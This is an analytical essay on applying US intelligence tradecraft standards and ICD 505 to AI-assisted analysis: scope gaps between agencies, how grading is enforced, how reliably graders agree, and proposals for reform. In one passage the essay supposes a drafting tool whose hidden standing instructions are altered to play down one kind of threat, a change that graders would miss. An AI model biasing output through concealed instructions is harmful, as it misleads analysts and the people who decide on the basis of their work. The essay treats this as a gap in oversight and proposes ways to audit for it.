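A model weakens the first of these reasons, because questioning the officer works if he knows what he left out, and here he does not. A call to the battery would have revealed the missing radar parts in a few minutes, but a fluent draft gives him less reason to make one. An estimate that uses a model therefore needs at least a note of how many reports a person read, even if the command sees no need for endnotes.

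Planning language can also cause trouble for the intelligence section, which does follow ICD 203. Military planners usually ask it for the enemy's "most likely" and "most dangerous" courses of action. "Most likely" is a ranking. If State A has five possible courses with chances of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 percent, the most likely one, at 30 percent, is "unlikely" on the ICD 203 scale. A model summarizing the plan could easily shorten "State A's most likely course is to deploy" to "State A will likely deploy", which would roughly double the stated chance. An analyst who takes material from a plan should give each course its own term from the scale.

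### Agencies under both sets of rules

Some organizations belong to both the Defense Department and the IC, including the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the NSA, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the intelligence elements of the armed services. The two sets of rules mostly complement each other, and where they overlap, an analyst can follow the stricter one. But it is hard to know when ICD 505 applies to a tool that the Defense Department supplies.

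For an element that is also part of a department, ICD 505 does not apply to AI that meets all three conditions in section C.1.c: the department makes it available, it "is not used for intelligence purposes", and it is not hosted on IC networks. If a department gives its whole workforce a chatbot on an ordinary department network, the chatbot is exempt only if it is not used for intelligence purposes.

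| Who uses the chatbot, and for what | ICD 203 | ICD 505 |
|---|---|---|
| DIA analyst drafts a travel request | No | No; all three conditions hold |
| DIA analyst drafts a travel request with a copy hosted on an IC network | No | Yes |
| DIA analyst summarizes foreign news for an assessment | Yes | Yes; an intelligence purpose |
| Analyst at a combatant command writes an assessment | Yes, through the Defense Department's instruction | Probably not |
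| Logistics officer at the same command writes an estimate | No | No |

ODNI does not define "intelligence purposes". If the DIA analyst asks the chatbot how long a missile launcher usually takes to repair, her question could count as general education, but the answer might determine what she assumes about the depot. The best test of an intelligence purpose is whether the output could affect what she writes in a product. Her question meets that test, and so does any request to tidy the wording of a judgment.

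It is also unclear whether the exclusion applies to the tool or to each use of it. If it applies to the tool, one analyst's question about launchers would bring the chatbot under ICD 505 for the whole agency, even when staff use it for travel requests. Applying the exclusion to each use separately is more sensible and gives the same result for the assessment.

Once ICD 505 applies, DIA has to approve the chatbot for that use, test it and audit it, even though the department runs the software. ICD 505 gives little guidance on how to do this beyond directing the IC's chief AI officer to "strive to consolidate and collaborate" on AI with the department. DIA could use the department's test results for general reliability, but it would still need its own tests of whether the chatbot leaves out contrary reports, because people who use it for travel requests have no reason to check for that.

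The fourth row of the table is the most awkward because combatant commands, which run US military operations in a region or field, are not on the National Security Act's list of IC members. ICD 203 applies to their analysts only because the Defense Department adopted it, and the department's instruction on analysis contains no equivalent of ICD 505. So DIA and a command could write about State A's missiles with the same chatbot, and only DIA would have to give its readers a notice. A commander who reads both might take the missing notice as a sign that nobody used AI. It is also unclear which rules apply to some staff, because DIA manages analytic resources for the commands' intelligence centers, and a DIA employee who works in one arguably remains "IC personnel".

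DIA may be able to close this gap without a new directive. Under the instruction, its director, or another senior official the director names, manages all-source analysis across the department. That manager issues guidance in collaboration with the other organizations that produce it, and monitors whether products follow joint and IC standards. A short rule requiring every all-source product to disclose substantial AI influence would fit within that role, though it would not apply to the logistics officer.

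The Department of Homeland Security has the same problem outside the military. Its revised AI directive covers the department's intelligence elements, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. The directive requires human oversight when a model's output is "a principal basis" for certain decisions with significant effects, such as effects on privacy or safety. A summary could substantially influence an assessment without being a principal basis for such a decision, so a department analyst could owe a notice under ICD 505 without triggering the directive's oversight rule. The department's chief AI officer may also waive any requirement of the directive, but a waiver would not remove a duty under ICD 505.

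### Why the judgment rules are general, and what that costs

The best reason to keep rules on judgment general is that analysts' work varies. ODNI's *ICD 203* lets elements fit the standards to each product, and the Defense Department similarly applies them "as appropriate to the level and type of analysis". A rule requiring analysts to read 80 reports before making a judgment would suit a major forecast but not a warning about an incoming strike. Weapons vary too, but each one goes through months or years of review, which leaves time to apply a detailed procedure.

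The speed of technological change is a weaker reason for keeping rules general, because the parts of exact rules that age quickly are definitions and technical limits. These can go out of date between revisions, and more than ten years passed between the first version of 3000.09 and the 2023 reissue. But the duties to record which model and version produced a piece of code and to name who approved a weapon will make sense for any future model.

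General rules also depend more on training, because analysts have to learn what counts as "appropriate." The DoD Office of Inspector General reported in 2023 that new analysts at several defense organizations had not received training on ICD 203's tradecraft standards during the pandemic. The organizations included the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the Marine Corps Intelligence Activity, the Office of Naval Intelligence and US Cyber Command. An untrained analyst could still look up the likelihood scale and apply it reasonably well, but not how much checking a model's draft deserves.

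Broad guidance also makes audits harder to interpret. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey that the Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog, published in October 2026. Officials on ten Defense Department AI projects answered questions about six "Responsible AI" tenets from a 2021 department memo. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the project continuously after deployment. Most projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and some were at an early stage. Because the tenets are broad, answers about alignment partly reflect how strictly each official reads them, and a more lenient official could have called the same project aligned. An auditor could check whether a team recorded its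 model's version without relying on that kind of judgment.

The department has shown that it can write exact rules about people's decisions without dictating what they decide. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo of 28 September 2026 on approving defenses against drones. The memo gives each approval hurdle an owner, a deadline and a route for escalation. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation, and requests unanswered for 30 days go to the secretary's front office. Commanders are to use their own judgment in weighing the risk of delay against the risk of using the system.

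That memo is meant to speed up approvals, so it is most exact about delay and refusal. The same method would work for a model's draft. An element could require the analyst to sign a line stating how many reports she read and what evidence she looked for against the judgment, and require the reviewer to see it before approving the product. This rule would answer four of the five questions without restricting her conclusion. It would also answer the fifth if no product could go out without the line. The rule would suit even a two-line warning, since an analyst with ten minutes can truthfully write that she read three reports and had no time to look for others.

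## How the standards are enforced and whether they should be rewritten

If an element made analysts sign a statement of how many reports they had read, someone would have to check it. The IC already has two sets of checks. Elements and ODNI grade finished products under ICD 203, and elements audit and register their AI under ICD 505.

### Grading the product

ODNI's deputy director for Mission Integration, who oversees analysis across the IC, sends every element the same rating criteria. Each element grades its own products, mainly against the nine tradecraft standards, and reports to Mission Integration once a year. Mission Integration also reviews products from across the IC, focusing each year on particular regions or subjects. ODNI prepares the findings for Congress and the elements, and selects exemplary products for training.

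The 2004 law, as codified in the U.S. Code, allows the person or office responsible for analytic integrity to manage analysis in general but prohibits direct involvement in producing any finished intelligence product.

ICD 203 directs elements to use grading results to improve training, and it attaches no penalty to a bad grade. Whether a grade also affects an analyst's bonus or promotion depends on the element. In December 2022, Congress ordered each element that does all-source analysis to report once on how it handles this.

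The Director once had to give the intelligence committees a yearly report on ODNI's reviews. Congress replaced the report with a briefing in 2019 and repealed the briefing requirement in December 2025. ICD 203 still requires Mission Integration to prepare findings for Congress, but a Director can amend the directive. ICD 203 does not require ODNI to publish the grades from its reviews, so outsiders cannot tell how often products fall short or on which standards.

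An analyst who thinks that someone has slanted a product to suit a policy first takes her concern to the person or office in her own element that handles such complaints. She can go to ODNI's Analytic Ombuds once she has exhausted the element's procedures, or earlier if she believes they would not keep her complaint confidential. The ombuds can counsel her, arbitrate, make recommendations or open an inquiry, but ICD 203 gives the ombuds no power to correct or withdraw a product. Confidentiality does not apply in cases of significant misconduct or a violation of law or ethics.

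The 2022 law adds some outside scrutiny. Every February the Director must send Congress the number and themes of the complaints, with a list of the products they concerned. Each element head must certify whether all the element's analysts have completed their annual training on ICD 203, which must be a separate course and cover how to report bias or political pressure. Both requirements lapse on 23 December 2027 unless Congress renews them. The training would continue, because ICD 203 also requires it.

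### Governing the system

The checks in ICD 505 apply to AI rather than to analytic products. Each element must be able to audit its AI for performance and compliance with the relevant guidance, do so periodically, and let its own personnel review and verify the results. ODNI does not review those audits the way Mission Integration oversees the elements' grading programs.

| Check | What it examines | Who does it | Who receives the result |
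|---|---|---|---|
| Product evaluation (ICD 203) | Finished products | Each element | Mission Integration, yearly |
| IC-wide review (ICD 203) | Finished products on chosen subjects | Mission Integration | Elements and Congress |
| Ombuds (ICD 203) | Complaints from analysts | Element's office, then ODNI's ombuds | The analyst; a yearly summary goes to Congress until 2027 |
| Audit (ICD 505) | Performance and compliance of AI | Each element | The element's own personnel |
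| Model registry (ICD 505) | Which models elements have | Elements, once ODNI has designated a registry | IC staff, with exceptions |
| Waiver reports (ICD 505) | Exceptions to minimum risk practices | The element that grants the waiver | The IC's chief AI officer and ODNI's civil liberties officer |
| Inventory (ICD 505) | Uses and systems under a restriction, and waivers | Each element | The IC's chief AI officer, on request |

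An element has to list in the inventory only the uses that fall under a restriction, so a tool that helps analysts summarize and draft would probably not appear there. The registry would include the tool's model, but the chief AI officer decides what an entry contains, and the entry may not show that analysts use the model to draft key judgments. The fullest record of that use is probably the element's own approval of it.

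### What neither set of checks reaches

If the State A product had gone out with the model's original judgment and without the eight depot reports, a grader could reasonably have given it high marks for its clear prose, sound endnotes, likelihood term and three alternatives. An auditor would have seen that the model summarized most test documents accurately, but neither reviewer would have learned that the analyst had read only the reports the draft cited.

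The closest thing to a check on an analyst is the rule that IC personnel must understand the appropriate use of each AI instance and keep to it. IC elements must have procedures for reporting misuse of AI and accept anonymous reports when appropriate. These procedures work only if someone notices the misuse, which is hard because an analyst who trusts a summary too much looks much like one who has checked it.

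An element could close the gap by combining the two checks on a small random sample of products. For each product, a reviewer would compare the tool's log with the notice to the customer and read some of the reports the analyst had not opened. The element in the earlier example sends out 1,000 products a month, 50 of which rest on evidence that a model selected and nobody checked. A sample of 10 would have about a 40 percent chance of including at least one of those 50, and a sample of 60 about a 95 percent chance. At two hours each, 60 reviews would take 120 hours a month, less than one full-time post.

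Enforcement has a similar gap for bias. ICD 505 tells elements to guard against unintended bias in AI, but it leaves *analytic* bias to ICD 203, whose graders review products, not tools. Suppose someone at an element changed its drafting tool's standing instructions so that drafts played down one kind of threat. Each product might look acceptable on its own. Analysts could complain to the ombuds, who may look into biased reporting, but each analyst would have only her own drafts as evidence. An auditor could find the instruction quickly if the element had told its auditors to look for that kind of bias.

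### Whether graders agree

In *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018) identified three assumptions behind ICD 203: that people can apply the standards consistently, that the standards capture the main elements of good reasoning, and that good reasoning leads to more accurate judgments. If people can't apply the standards consistently, the grades they give cannot show much about the other two assumptions.

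Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) tested the first assumption in *Better Together*. They recruited 15 people who had research degrees or were working toward them, all experienced in marking essays, and trained them for two hours on ODNI's rating scale. Each then graded the same 64 short reports, which volunteers and junior analysts had written about four invented intelligence problems. The researchers left out the standard on explaining changes from earlier analysis because these problems had no earlier analysis.

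They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which runs from 0 to 1. It is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between reports rather than from who graded them.

| Graders per report | Agreement | Conventional label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | Poor |
| 2 | 0.50 | Fair |
| 3 | 0.61 | Good |
| 6 | 0.77 | Excellent |
| 15 | 0.90 | Excellent |

With one grader, only about 37 percent of the variation in scores reflected differences between the reports. Averaging several graders' scores cancels out some of their individual strictness and error, so Marcoci and colleagues advise using at least three. The standard on visual information reduced reliability the most. Without it, three graders reached a reliability of 0.76, almost as high as six graders using the full scale.

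The graders were new to the scale, and the problems were simpler than real ones. Experienced graders might agree more, but harder problems might reduce agreement, and Marcoci and colleagues do not claim to know which effect is larger. They report that ODNI used several assessors for each product, a practice their results support. An intelligence element that relies on one assessor has more reason to doubt its ratings.

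An element needs at least three graders to judge a single product. To find out whether AI-assisted products are worse than others on average, it needs fewer gradings in total if it grades more products with one grader each. Suppose that 100 products would be enough to reveal the difference if grades were perfectly reliable. With one grader each, the element needs about 100 / 0.366, or 273 products, and the same number of gradings. With three graders each, it needs about 164 products but 493 gradings. This assumes that the element assigns graders at random, so that the strictest do not all receive AI-assisted work.

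The graders' complaints matter more for AI than the statistics do. They called parts of the exercise "box-ticking," because a report earned marks for containing a feature whether or not it was done well. One said the scale "rewarded just putting headings and separating information." Another objected that a writer who explained a probability badly could score lower than one who did not explain it. Language models are very good at supplying headings, caveats and separated assumptions, so a scale with these faults would tend to score their drafts too highly.

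The scale's criterion for accurate judgments has a related weakness. Graders rated judgments as "unclear," "conditioned" or "unconditioned." These ratings describe how plainly a writer commits to a conclusion, and graders did not check whether the conclusion proved true. "State A will move its missiles" would do well on this criterion even if State A never moved them.

Models could serve as extra graders at little cost, but the evidence on how well they grade is mixed. The judging model used by Zhong and colleagues largely agreed with human experts, while the two models that rated citations for *OpenBioRQ* differed noticeably on a fairly simple question. Neither test used ODNI's scale. Repeated gradings by one model would also tend to miss the same problems, so ten of them would add much less than ten people. If an element's drafting tool checks a draft against the standards before a similar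 model grades it, a high mark may only show that the two models agree about what a good product looks like. People should grade at least a sample, without seeing the model's mark.

### ODNI's cuts and the dispute over politicization

The review program and the ombuds both depend on Mission Integration. *Gradually, and Then Suddenly* (Curlee and Feinberg, 2026) reports that Bill Pulte, who became acting Director after Tulsi Gabbard resigned, fired the head of that office in one of his first acts. He also dismissed at least 21 career staff of the National Intelligence Council, the IC's most senior analytic body. ODNI had already shrunk; Gabbard told a cabinet meeting on 30 April 2025 that it was "25 percent smaller," according to The Contrarian. Jay Clayton, whom Trump nominated as the permanent Director, held the post by October 2026.

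It is unclear whether the people who grade products or the ombuds's staff were among those who left. ICD 203 still assigns their duties, but a vacancy at the top matters because the ombuds reports to the head of Mission Integration, who also sends out the criteria and chooses what ODNI reviews.

Trump's case for change is that the agencies were already political. During the 2024 campaign he said they had "been weaponized" and promised a complete overhaul, according to The Cipher Brief's *The Office of the Director of National Intelligence*. In July 2025 Gabbard alleged treason over the Obama administration's handling of intelligence on Russia and the 2016 election. If that charge were right, ICD 203 had failed well before anyone cut ODNI, since its reviews and ombuds were in place at the time. Replacing the people in charge would then be a reasonable remedy, and a president is entitled to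 choose senior officials anyway.

Critics think Gabbard did what she accused others of doing. In *Tulsi Gabbard abandoned intelligence standards with Obama treason allegation*, O'Neill (2025), a retired CIA executive, argues that her claim did not meet the ICD 203 standards for analysts on transparency about sources, stated confidence and objectivity. Curlee and Feinberg's main example is from May 2025. The National Intelligence Council had assessed that the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua did not enter the United States at President Maduro's direction, which undercut the administration's position in court. By their account, Gabbard's chief of staff pressed the council's acting chair to "rethink" the assessment, and Gabbard removed him after he refused.

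Managers can properly ask an analyst to reconsider a judgment because of evidence, but not because of policy. They ask analysts to reconsider every day, and ICD 203 tells analysts to consider contrary information. Removing someone who would not change an inconvenient judgment makes policy the likelier reason for the request. The critics are openly hostile to the administration, and the writer in The Contrarian knew the removed officials personally, so their account is not neutral. But the standard on political independence exists to prevent the sequence of events they describe, and the administration's general charge of weaponization does not explain what was wrong with this assessment.

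Curlee and Feinberg also doubt the ombuds's independence because the ombuds answers to the same leaders who would apply any pressure. ICD 203 requires the ombuds to operate independently and hold no other post at ODNI, but it gives the ombuds no fixed term and no protection from dismissal.

### Four positions on revising ICD 203

ODNI has so far acted as if the standards suffice. When it wrote ICD 505, it left ICD 203 unchanged and told elements to design AI that lets people meet the existing rules. There is a good case for this, because a product must describe its sources and explain its uncertainty whatever software its writer used, and a rule that does not mention software does not go out of date when the software changes. Curlee and Feinberg, who think that ICD 203 improved matters only modestly, note that its ideas differ little from those in Sherman Kent's 1949 book on strategic intelligence.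 This similarity weakens ODNI's claim to have reformed analysis, but it also suggests that the principles can survive a change of tools.

McMahon (2024), a senior government analyst who wrote *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* as a fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center, partly agrees. He argues that the word "methodologies" in standard 1 is broad enough to cover AI, and so is the duty to be alert to existing judgments. But an analyst may not know that AI sorted the material before it reached her, so she cannot always describe AI's role.

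His main proposal is that the tools should themselves be able to meet the standards. He worked this out for two of the nine, chosen because a simple tool and a sample dataset could test them. To satisfy standard 3, on separating information from judgment, a tool has to:

- cite source documents, so that an analyst can trace and recreate a finding;
- mark which words come directly from a record;
- report facts without characterizing them unless asked;
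- explain the basis for any characterization it does make;
- keep its assumptions consistent, and revise them when new information arrives.

McMahon illustrates the third and fourth points with a surveillance report on a suspected spy. The tool should report that the driver ran stop lights and went the wrong way down a one-way street, not simply that he drove "evasively." It may then suggest that he was trying to detect surveillance, citing a source that describes such behavior. For standard 4, on alternatives, the tool should also explain why each alternative is weaker than the main judgment. In the State A case, that would have pushed the model to explain why it rejected a delay for repairs, if it had generated that alternative.

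He would also amend the objectivity standard in ICD 203 to require analysts using generative AI to rely on "their own, independent judgment," be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence, and follow the IC's AI ethics framework. ICD 505 currently makes that framework mandatory only as a safeguard for civil liberties and privacy. He wants a permanent working group on AI and the standards, and a "pre-mortem" in which one committee imagines how analysts will use a tool in a crisis and another works out how that could produce an intelligence failure.

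ODNI adopted something close to his rule for tools seven months later, in ICD 505, but not his rule for analysts. The amendment would settle whose judgment a product contains, but it would be hard to enforce because a grader cannot tell from a finished product whether the analyst's judgment was independent. The grader would also need a record, such as a judgment the analyst wrote before opening the draft.

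A contributor to The Cipher Brief complains instead that tradecraft risks becoming a "performative, backward-looking bureaucratic exercise." Customers can now buy satellite images, intercepts and AI analysis from companies, so the IC has to offer something more useful. The contributor notes that relevance to the customer comes fifth among ICD 203's nine standards, on the sixth of eight pages, and cites Kent's view that analysis nobody can use is worthless.

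The place on the list is weak evidence, since ODNI does not rank the nine tradecraft standards, and timeliness is one of the five broader standards above them. The complaint about bureaucracy is stronger, because Marcoci and colleagues' graders made much the same one. The article calls for standards that cover the data given to a model, the prompts and the reasons for choosing that model, with the rules built into the tools, so it is not a case for fewer rules. It also calls for ways to show uncertainty in dashboards and maps, where a sharp image can suggest more confidence than the intelligence supports.

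The article does not fully address one danger of putting the customer first. Usefulness and independence usually go together, but they conflict when a customer would find a different answer more useful. The Tren de Aragua assessment, for example, was highly relevant and unwelcome. If ODNI moves relevance up the list, it should say that relevance governs which questions analysts answer, not what they conclude.

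The most radical proposals would change how intelligence is produced. Schlickenmaier, a former CIA senior analyst, argues in *Software-Defined Intelligence*, published in *Studies in Intelligence*, that generative AI is increasing the pressure for radical change in intelligence processes. He proposes a new way of thinking about the whole craft, in six forms, with investments and policy changes to bring it about. He warns that without change the intelligence community (IC) could become obsolete before it knows it. A 2023 article published by the CIA had already held up the software industry as a model, on the ground that new systems had not fundamentally changed how the IC produces finished analysis. *After the Intelligence Cycle*, in The Cipher Brief, proposes reconsidering the whole sequence from collection to dissemination, which it traces to a time when information was scarce and experts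 were concentrated in a few places.

If they are right, ICD 203 has a problem that better wording would not solve, because its standards apply to a product that an analyst finishes and sends. A commander who asks a system about State A's missiles and then asks three follow-up questions may receive four answers that nobody wrote or reviewed and nobody will grade. The answers could not report an analyst's confidence, because no analyst would have produced them.

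These positions differ on whether someone can judge the quality of analysis by reading the finished product. If so, the present standards suffice and grading will catch bad work, with or without AI. McMahon's proposals make sense if reviewers also need to see the tool's steps. The Cipher Brief contributor would judge a product largely by what the customer can do with it. Schlickenmaier's side expects the question to matter less each year because there will be fewer finished products to read.

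On present evidence, reading the finished product is not enough to check the analysis. The missing depot reports would not show in it, and single graders agree poorly even about what does show. That is a reason to change how elements check analysis before changing the nine standards, which still describe what a customer needs to know. ODNI could take the first step without amending ICD 203. Mission Integration, which issues the rating criteria and may refine the review program, could tell graders to ask for the tool's log whenever a model selected the evidence. The case for rewriting the standards will become much stronger if customers start getting most of their answers directly from software. Each answer would then need its sources, likelihood and confidence attached automatically, and ODNI would have to name a person who is accountable for the system that produced it.

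### ODNI's draft AI policy

ODNI was reportedly drafting a new AI policy framework in March 2026. It is unclear whether the office finished one, but as of July no new directive seemed to have replaced ICD 505. In June, NSPM-11 changed the presidential policy that a framework would have to follow, and Pulte took over ODNI soon afterward.

In August 2024 John Beieler, then the IC's AI chief, described ICD 505 as a work in progress that covered matters such as ethical use and monitoring models after deployment, and he intended it to last regardless of who was in charge (The Washington Times, 2024). It has since remained in force under Directors chosen by a different president.

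Any new framework would have to build on section 3334m of the U.S. Code, which already prescribes some of the IC's AI policies. Those policies must include guidelines on how to audit models and what documents to give the auditors, when to test models against attempts to sabotage them, and how to track other systems that depend on a model when an element retrains or retires it. Tracking those systems would help analysts directly, because a likelihood estimate calibrated against one version of a model may be wrong for the next. But these guidelines all concern models, so if ODNI's framework covers only what the statute lists, an element could comply fully and still have no check on whether the State A analyst read the reports.
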